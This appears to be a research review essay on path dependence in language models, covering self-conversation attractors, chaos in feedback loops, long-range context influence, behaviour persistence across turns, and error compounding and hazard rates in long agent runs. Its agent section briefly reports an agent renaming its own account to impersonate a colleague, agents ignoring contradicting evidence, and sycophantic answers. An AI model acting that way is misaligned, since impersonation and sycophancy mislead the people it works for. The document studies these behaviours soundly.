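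Inserting a passage into a replace loop changed the ending in almost every run, but the passage became the entire next input, so the software itself had changed the state. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the passage for one step and kept the model's own output as the next state, the share of changed endings fell to between 12% and 32%. This correction lowered the share by 60 to 80 percentage points in replace loops and by 14 to 34 in append loops.

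When five tokens of neutral text were added to a dialogue between a curious user and a helpful assistant, both played by the model, the ending changed in 62% of runs. That is a high rate for so little text, and it could mean that these dialogues vary a lot even when nothing is added. The 35% baseline doesn't show whether they do, because it was measured in append loops.

Kaplanski repeated some experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, but both models are small and come from OpenAI. The sizes of these effects could differ in newer or larger models.

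### Evidence for an attractor

Runs can produce similar outputs for simpler reasons than convergence. If a model tends to mention the sea in everything it writes, every run will mention the sea from start to finish without having converged on it. Runs from the same prompt may also end alike because the prompt determines the subject.

Evidence for an attractor should therefore show that runs starting from different texts become more alike over time, that they return after a disturbance more often than chance would predict, and that the pattern holds when researchers measure similarity differently. Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes at least three of four tests: the current text predicts the final cluster, runs stay in or revisit a pattern more than chance would predict, the result holds with different ways of representing the text, and runs converge or return.

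The paraphrasing cycles meet this standard fairly well, since many sentences led to cycles that survived small edits. Still, the runs shared only a pattern of alternation. Each sentence led to its own pair of wordings because the task was to preserve its meaning.

### Models in conversation with themselves

The best-known attractor claim comes from Anthropic's 2025 safety report on its own model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed elaborate gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank space as "silence". Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

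Across 200 30-turn conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same sequence.

These conversations had similar openings and the same model on both sides, so they show that the ending was reproducible but give little evidence about the range of starting points that lead to it. Anthropic's automated safety tests are more informative because they gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13% of those conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage.

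In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) cite an explanation by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. They also tested several models under more controlled conditions. Two copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. The lists for different models started out similar and then diverged. When some debates were repeated with different random seeds, they ended with similar lists, and different models still diverged when the copies had no assigned side.

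One of the paper's measures can't establish that the models' endpoints are separate. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score is above 1 whenever the endpoints vary at all. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would each score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that.

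When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. On a scale from 0 (the model's usual endpoint in debates with itself) to 1 (its partner's usual endpoint), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

Some of that movement could be chance. A model's movement and the direction of its partner are both measured from the endpoint of the model's debate with itself. If that endpoint was unusual, an ordinary repeat of the same debate would, on average, also appear to move towards the partner. What the models wrote is more direct evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves.

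Later tests found similar patterns in other models and different ones in newer versions of Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached the spiritual stages in the first half of their self-conversations and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the conversations by assigning them to one of six stages in a fixed order. This method can only detect patterns within the expected sequence.

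*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations for each of several models. The topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than in the 2025 report, probably because that report counted any conversation that explored consciousness. The differences between versions suggest that training can change where these conversations lead.

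Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told individual agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted, then fed each agent's output back to it for ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all three of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three. Grok 4's behaviour varied even at temperature zero. It built a project in one run, experimented on its own creativity in another and philosophised in the third. Each model had only three runs, and an operator answered the agents' questions, so the study can't show how stable these patterns are.

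### Chaos

A chaotic process stays within limits but never settles into a cycle, and tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially. The term applies to processes without randomness. When a model samples its tokens, two runs from the same prompt can diverge because their random draws differ, so their divergence isn't evidence of chaos.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, removed the randomness of sampling by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model always pick the most likely token. They then made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network. In about 90% of pairs, the original and altered runs produced identical tokens at first, then differed at one token and quickly diverged. Rounding errors have a similar effect at temperature zero.

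Because of the sudden jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not reliably estimate the rate of exponential growth, the usual test for chaos. They also limited how far back the network could read. At some intermediate limits, the altered prompt dropped out of range before any token changed, and the runs never diverged. When the model sampled at temperature 0.6, a geometric pattern in its final layer that the researchers had interpreted as a sign of chaos broke down. Their results are therefore evidence of sensitivity in text generated without sampling, and weaker evidence of chaos.

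Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found stronger evidence of chaos in a different kind of loop. Jones fed back an average of the numerical representations of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the last, so the context never grew.

In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, changing the temperature or adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activity moved the loop between repetition and chaos. Jones proved that some cycles in the smallest model are attractors in the strict mathematical sense, meaning that they attract all sufficiently close starting points. Chaotic loops were far more sensitive to rounding than periodic ones. Changing only how the computer grouped requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192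 periodic ones.

Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system. The findings are most relevant to some experimental reasoning methods that feed averaged tokens back into a model, although their contexts usually grow too.

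## How far the influence of earlier text reaches, and how the network carries it

In ordinary prose, a passage's influence on later tokens fades slowly, and text a thousand tokens back still slightly improves a model's predictions. The network carries this influence forward by using what it computed at earlier tokens when it processes each new one. Some researchers describe models as "trapped" in a behaviour or "committed" to an error, but their evidence is weaker than those words suggest.

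### Influence by distance

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how much earlier text at different distances improves a model's predictions. Barenholtz took a 30-token passage from the middle of each of 449 documents and had Llama-3.1-8B predict it, first with none of the preceding text, then with the last token, the last two, the last four, and so on up to 1,024. At each length, Barenholtz recorded the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words in the passage.

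Part of the gain comes just from knowing which words the text uses. To remove that part, Barenholtz repeated every measurement with the preceding words in random order and subtracted the resulting gain from the original gain. Dividing the remainder by the number of tokens added gives the benefit per token of having the text in its proper order.

In ten collections of writing and speech in seven languages, this benefit fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens, with an average exponent of 1.04. A token 200 places back contributes about half as much as one 100 places back. This decay is much slower than exponential. If influence halved every 100 tokens, a token 1,000 places back would have about 1/500 the influence of one 100 places back, compared with 1/10 under 1/d.

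If a token's influence falls as 1/d, where d is its distance back in tokens, the stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back has as much total influence as the stretch from 10 to 100, because it contains ten times as many tokens with a tenth of the influence each. When influence was measured by log-probability instead of perplexity, the average exponent was 1.18, so each tenfold stretch would contribute about a third less than the nearer one.

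Perplexity also falls with longer context on random tokens, so the raw curve alone would be misleading. Once Barenholtz subtracted the gain from shuffled text, random sequences showed almost no effect. DNA and protein sequences, tested with specialised models, didn't follow the same curve either.

The exact order of distant words matters less than the 1/d curve might suggest. When Barenholtz shuffled only a distant stretch and left the nearer text intact, the effect fell faster than 1/d, with an exponent of about 1.3. Most of the long-range benefit came from the content of whole sentences, though any single distant sentence probably matters little. Removing a sentence within 32 tokens of the passage made the prediction worse about 90% of the time. Beyond 500 tokens, removing one made it worse 55% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

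*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measures how much a tiny change in the numbers representing an earlier token would alter the probability of the next token. Across 16 models, this sensitivity fell as a power of the distance between the tokens, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, and it fell more slowly in larger models. Between a fifth and a third of the total sensitivity came from more than 512 tokens back. Models without attention showed the same kind of decay, so attention isn't the only mechanism that can produce it.

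The two sets of exponents don't conflict, because changing an early token can alter a prediction without making it better or worse on average. The influence of earlier text may reach further in larger models because long-range patterns are harder to learn. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn to make predictions that need only a few tokens of context before they learn to make ones that need more than 256.

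Both measurements are averages over existing text. They don't show how long a model's own mistake affects what it writes, and an average can hide rare tokens with a large effect, such as the secret word in a game of Hangman.

### How a later token reads an earlier one

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens, weights those tokens' values by how well their keys match, and adds the result to the current token's representation, the list of numbers the network uses for that token.

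The next layer computes new keys and values from these updated representations, so a later token can use the results of earlier computation as well as the earlier words. Information can also travel in stages, from one token to a second and then to a third, so a head's direct attention to a distant token does not fully measure that token's influence. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that attention strength in four models fell exponentially over short distances and then levelled off, unlike the power laws above.

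Some attention heads learn to copy earlier text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as one that responds to a repeated token A by predicting B, the token that followed A earlier. Suppose a story mentions "Ana Silva" and later reaches "Ana" again, with each name a single token. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded in the representation of "Silva" that "Ana" came before it. At the second "Ana", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Silva" and raise its probability as the next token. The head works the same way whoever wrote the name, so it can also copy a surname that the model got wrong.

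Induction heads contribute to learning from context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching them off reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

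Copying also depends on parts of the network other than induction heads. In separate tests on small models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head and the block in the same layer that processes each token on its own. Removing the block damaged copying at least as much as removing the head. That comparison may understate the heads' combined role, since *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

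Copying could help explain why a model repeats a wrong answer planted in its history, but it is a poor explanation for the new mistakes models make in a running sum.

### Tracking a changing state

A model can't rely on copying when the context describes a series of changes. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the current order after each of 100 such rearrangements, using three or five objects.

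A 12-layer network that applied one rearrangement per layer could handle only about 12 steps. The trained models appeared to use one of two faster methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 128. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the exact order by combining steps in a similar way.

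The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the current order from the network's representations. In deeper layers, the probes worked on much longer sequences, as expected under both methods. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the representations affect the answer by replacing them with ones from a run that had a different first rearrangement, a technique called activation patching. The results were consistent with both methods, although other computations could produce similar results.

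Both methods rebuild the current order from the list of changes instead of updating a stored order one step at a time. The models became unreliable on sequences much longer than those they were trained on. A model that writes down intermediate results can read the latest one instead of rebuilding it, but any mistake in that result then affects the next step. The experiments used models trained for this task, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods to follow events in ordinary language.

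### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Examples in the context can also change how a network represents familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. After about 1,400 tokens, the average representations of the words in a late layer formed a similar grid, although the model had received only the list.

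When the researchers scrambled the days of the week into a new circular order, the representations included the new order, but the usual one remained more prominent. These results are mostly correlations, but in a preliminary intervention, changing the representations along the main directions of the grid affected the model's ability to pick a valid next word. The grid could arise in a fairly simple way. In such a list the previous word is always a neighbour, so an attention head that mixes some of the previous word into each representation would make neighbours more alike.

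Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B could use these grids for anything else. The models reliably continued the list with a valid word when it was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to write a marker before the next word, even though their representations reflected the grid about as well.

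In another task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. Most did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when given each word's coordinates, so those models could often learn the rule itself.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words were arranged in a line but still failed on grids. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the experiments show that finding information in a network, even with a very accurate probe, isn't enough to predict how the model will behave.

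### Repeated behaviour and the "geometric trap"

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a behaviour in one turn of a conversation makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. The researchers simulated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on each of six question sets. The behaviours were wrong answers to trivia questions, refusals, and sycophancy, which here means letting the user's confidence or self-doubt override the facts. The questions were ordered so that each resembled the one before.

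They described each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent. Their measure adds the probability that a present behaviour repeats to the probability that an absent one stays absent. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. On the Do-Not-Answer question set, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and answered 70% of the time after an answer, so the sum is 1.59. Subtracting 1 gives 0.59, the 59-point difference between the refusal rate after a refusal (89%) and after an answer (30%).

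The table gives this difference for three set-ups. The first two columns are averages over the three models, and the last is for Llama alone.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in sequence | Questions in random order | Same question after different turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 57 | 9 | 17 |
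| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Rejecting a correct answer that the user doubts | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Accepting a wrong answer from a confident user | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that history has more effect when a conversation stays on one topic. But the model may refuse two similar requests in a row because it would refuse either one in any conversation. As with the urn and the coin, a run of similar outcomes can come from a shared cause.

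To separate these explanations, the researchers drew questions from a smaller pool, so that the same question came up after different turns. They then compared Llama's behaviour on the same questions after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The differences were between 3 and 20 points. On Do-Not-Answer, the difference fell from 59 points to 5, so the similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains most of the original effect. More of the effect remained for sycophancy.

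This comparison is stronger evidence than the original correlation, but the researchers didn't vary only the model's previous answer, so the earlier conversations could differ in other ways. They acknowledge that their work doesn't demonstrate causation. Experiments that replace a model's earlier replies provide more direct evidence that those replies affect later ones.

Newer commercial models gave broadly similar results when asked similar questions in sequence. Excluding the refusal tests, the differences ranged from 2 to 23 points for GPT-5 and from −1 to 40 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

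For the geometric measure, Simhi and colleagues took the open models' representations at the first token of each answer, from a layer 85% of the way through the network. They separately averaged the representations of answers with and without a behaviour, then calculated the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 for wrong answers.

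Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles were associated with more repetition (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers call this a "geometric trap". They also found that when a behaviour changed between turns, the representation turned by only 77% of the full angle on average, which they interpret as a trace of the previous state. However, answers at a change may often be borderline cases, whose representations would lie between the two averages anyway.

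Putting the questions in random order tests the trap. Most of the repetition disappeared, but the angles hardly changed. For Llama on Do-Not-Answer, the angle was 54 degrees with similar questions and 52 with random ones. A large angle means that the network represents refusing and answering very differently, but it evidently doesn't stop the model from switching between them.

Even the strongest repetition would fade quickly in a two-state chain. A difference of 59 points after one turn would fall to 35 after two and 7 after five. The real effect may last somewhat longer, because behaviour two and three turns back also helped to predict the next turn. Neither pattern is enough to call the effect a "trap". To show that the geometry makes a behaviour persist, researchers would need to change the representations while keeping the conversation the same.

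### Replacing activations in right and wrong answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports an experiment that changed representations in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar generated 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts each produced at least two correct and two wrong answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", and sometimes with "Yangon", the country's largest city.

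The correct and wrong runs usually diverged strongly once the model had generated the first token of each. They couldn't have diverged earlier, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities until the sampler picks different tokens. In the Myanmar example, the first token largely determines which city the model names.

Akarlar then tested whether a wrong run could be made correct, or the reverse. Akarlar replaced the run's representation at one layer and one generated token with the one from a run of the same prompt that had the opposite outcome, then let the model continue. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

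| Replacement | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run becomes wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Wrong run becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

This intervention gives some evidence that the replaced numbers affect the answer. Representations from a correct run of a different prompt corrected only 12.5% of wrong runs, as did representations from another wrong run of the same prompt. But 33.3% is the highest result from 28 layers, and Akarlar didn't adjust the statistical test for choosing the best layer.

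Akarlar concludes that wrong answers are an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that the model was usually wrong on these prompts. When Akarlar reran them without replacement, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. A replacement that merely made the model start afresh would therefore spoil most correct runs and fix few wrong ones. Ruling this out would require controls on correct runs too, such as replacing the representation in one correct run with that from another, but Akarlar ran controls only on wrong runs.

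The results also varied between experiments. Replacing the representation at layer 20 at the same step made 87.5% of correct runs wrong in one experiment and 58.3% in another. Replacements meant to correct wrong runs succeeded 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of the time in three experiments. Akarlar reports that this rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the replacement covered four steps instead of one, but with 24 trials the difference is only five runs.

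A separate probe predicted from the prompt alone how often the model would answer wrongly, with a correlation of 0.78 across all prompts. Within individual types of prompt, such as questions about invented people and places, the correlation was weak or absent. The probe therefore seems mainly to have detected the type of prompt, so the overall correlation isn't evidence that the model had committed to a particular answer.

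"Commitment" is a reasonable term if it means only that a wrong answer becomes much more likely after the model writes "Yangon". The experiment doesn't show a hidden commitment beyond that word. Replacing one representation leaves "Yangon" in the context, where the network can still use it when processing every later token, so the text itself may make the error hard to correct. In ordinary generation, deleting the word would also remove its influence on the network's representations. To provide evidence for an attractor, an experiment would have to show that runs return to the same error even when the wrong word is no longer there to copy.

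## Long agent runs and the statistics of failure

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps on one task, so even a small effect of each mistake on the next step could determine whether the agent succeeds. In records of long runs, mistakes come in clusters, and agents often fail to recover from the first one. But the same clusters would appear if some tasks were harder than others. Curves showing success falling as tasks get longer are ambiguous in the same way, and repeating each task only partly resolves this.

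### Runs of the same model on the same task

Comparing a model's successes and failures on the same task holds difficulty constant. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with records from Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in applications such as calendars, email and online shops. Twenty-two models from 2025 attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, the model failed every time in 65%, succeeded every time in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, solved 57% of the tasks at least once but 31% all three times.

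For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Lee then scored each run's overlap with that list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. If the list contains "read", "search" and "write", and a run used "read", "search" and "delete", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

When a model both succeeded and failed at the same task, its successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than its failed ones. The scores did not clearly differ during the first half of the runs. Lee concludes that agents drift away from the usual solution gradually, and that the drift reinforces itself. Agents were 22.7 percentage points more likely to call an unlisted tool if their previous call was also to an unlisted tool. This estimate compares calls within the same run, so it isn't explained by some runs having more unlisted calls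 overall.

Unusual calls could still cluster for ordinary reasons. An agent that needs to read five web pages will call the same tool five times in a row, and agents retried the failed tool after about 47% of errors.

Failure can also cause low overlap. In one task, GLM-4.6 had to fetch some data and write a file, and its successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in a different format and made 32 more calls to tools outside the list. It never wrote the file, so it lost points for omitting a tool that agents use near the end. This may partly explain why the difference between successful and failed runs appears late.

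Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in model ability and task difficulty, but not other effects of random sampling. For example, an agent that happens to misread the request can choose unusual tools and also fail because of the misreading. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both.

Lee also estimates that if the third of runs with the lowest overlap were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not test this in an experiment. The calculation assumes that the restarted runs would use tools as successful runs do, and that this would make them succeed as often as the statistical model predicts.

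### First mistakes and recovery

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes directly in 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and took the task off any path to a solution, even if a later step could bring it back. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

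Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged their first mistake, according to language models that read their later reasoning. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, so the end of a record often did not show what had gone wrong.

Surprisingly, the type of agent that noticed its mistakes more often recovered from them less often. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues suggest that software tests and error messages help agents fix problems they haven't recognised in their reasoning. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers describe their recovery findings as only directional because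 the samples were small. The recovery figures also exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single turning point.

The researchers also calculated how often a step was wrong, depending on the step before it:

| Kind of task | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures combine steps from many different runs, so they don't show that one mistake causes the next. Suppose 92% of runs have errors on 1% of their steps, the other 8% have errors on half of theirs, and no error affects any later step. If all runs are equally long, a step is wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one. These rates are almost identical to the software figures. Labeling may add to the clustering, because annotators may mark five steps as wrong when an agent carries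 out one bad plan over five steps.

A mistake can also occur long before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The earliest error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Lee found that successful and failed runs look alike at first. Both findings can be true, because an agent can make an early error by using the usual tools with the wrong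 file or recipient.

None of the agents' responses in the 95 runs removed the original fault. This is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contained only failed runs. The labels are also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues tested six models on finding the first mistake in a failed run, the best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7% and 25%, respectively.

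Even human readers can blame the wrong event for a failure. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues searched, a content filter stopped the model in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators mostly blamed one of the other agents.

### Independent errors

The simplest model of a long run has no path dependence. Every step is correct with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error makes the task fail. The probability of success after t steps is then

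p × p × … × p = pᵗ

Half of the runs succeed at the length t where pᵗ = 1/2, which gives t = ln(1/2)/ln(p). This is about 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 with 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

People often say that errors "compound" in long tasks, which can mean two things. One is that the chance of finishing without an error shrinks with every step, even if no error makes another more likely. The other is self-conditioning, in which errors already in the context make later errors more likely.

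### Clean and contaminated runs

A two-state model can include self-conditioning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean run errs on 1% of steps and becomes contaminated when it errs. A contaminated run errs on 10% of steps and has a 5% chance of becoming clean again after each step.

In the long run, moves from clean to contaminated must be as frequent as moves back. If c is the share of steps on which the run is contaminated, then

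(1 − c) × 0.01 = c × 0.05

so c = 1/6. The long-run error rate is

5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 10% = 2.5%

Runs that start clean have an average error rate of 1% on the first step, 1.7% after ten steps and 2.4% after fifty. Average accuracy falls early and then levels off because recoveries eventually balance new errors.

Contamination does not affect the chance of completing a task that fails at the first error, because the context contains no errors until then. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Contamination matters only if the task can still succeed after an error, for example because the agent can rerun a test and repair its program.

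The table shows how much recovery matters if a task survives one error but fails at the second. In the last row, the error rate is 1% throughout.

| Chance of recovery per step | Long-run error rate | No errors in 100 steps | At most one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 37% | 43% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 37% | 51% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 37% | 62% |
| No contamination | 1.0% | 37% | 74% |

Two agents with the same chance of avoiding a first error can therefore have considerably different success rates on tasks that allow for mistakes. The 30.5% that Rahman and colleagues report is the share of whole runs that succeeded, so it can't be used as the per-step recovery rate in this model. The model also keeps the recovery rate fixed, though a real one might fall as wrong text accumulates.

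### Constant and declining hazard rates

Much of the evidence about long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the agent succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. An agent that hadn't yet failed would have the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of steps. The time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

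The model predicts that an agent's horizon for 80% success is 32% as long as its horizon for 50% success. METR estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes, which is 25% of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

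Human results didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%, and the gap is even larger than the paper reports. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the curve may combine people of different ability.

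In February 2026 a new analysis of METR's data changed Ord's mind. It used a Weibull curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The number s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as t grows if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

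For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds 35% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore considers estimates of very high reliability deeply uncertain.

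### Differences between tasks

The hazard curve for a mix of tasks can decline even when the hazard within each task is constant, so a declining curve doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks have a hazard of 1% per minute and half have a hazard of 10%. The combined hazard falls from 5.5% in the first minute to 3.5% after ten minutes and 1.5% after thirty, because most of the attempts still running are on the easier tasks.

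Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, made it exact. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty, Z, so that an agent's probability of success on it is

exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

Here k describes how the hazard changes within a task, and the spread of Z describes how tasks differ. Zhao proved that a Weibull curve fitted across tasks could come from any within-task k at least as large as the fitted one. If the fitted value is 0.6, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.6), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), given a suitable spread of difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same curve.

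The log-logistic curve has the same problem. Its slope gives only a lower bound on the within-task k, so a steep enough slope can rule out a constant hazard, but a rising hazard is possible at any slope. As with the Pólya urn and the biased coin, processes with different causes can produce identical records.

### What repeated runs add

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes capability, defined as success on a single attempt, from reliability, which requires consistent success over repeated attempts. Zhao uses repeated attempts to separate the hazard within a task from differences between tasks.

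If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

exp(−2Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

Requiring two successes instead of one has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if k is 1, 1.41 times as long if k is 2, and four times as long if k is 0.5. Comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two therefore gives an estimate of k, regardless of the spread of difficulty.

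Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% confidence interval for k lay entirely below 1, so they give no clear evidence that the hazard declines within tasks.

The results suggest a rising hazard for some of the stronger models. Zhao compared runs from different batches because runs that start together may share a technical fault. The interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five of the strongest models in the older release, and for three of the five models with enough data in the newer release.

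The median estimate of k across the strongest models in the newer release was about 1.9. At that value, two runs would both succeed half the time on tasks about 70% as long as the single-run horizon, compared with 50% under a constant hazard.

The results for the newer release depend on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely above 1. Zhao also ran many comparisons without adjusting for their number.

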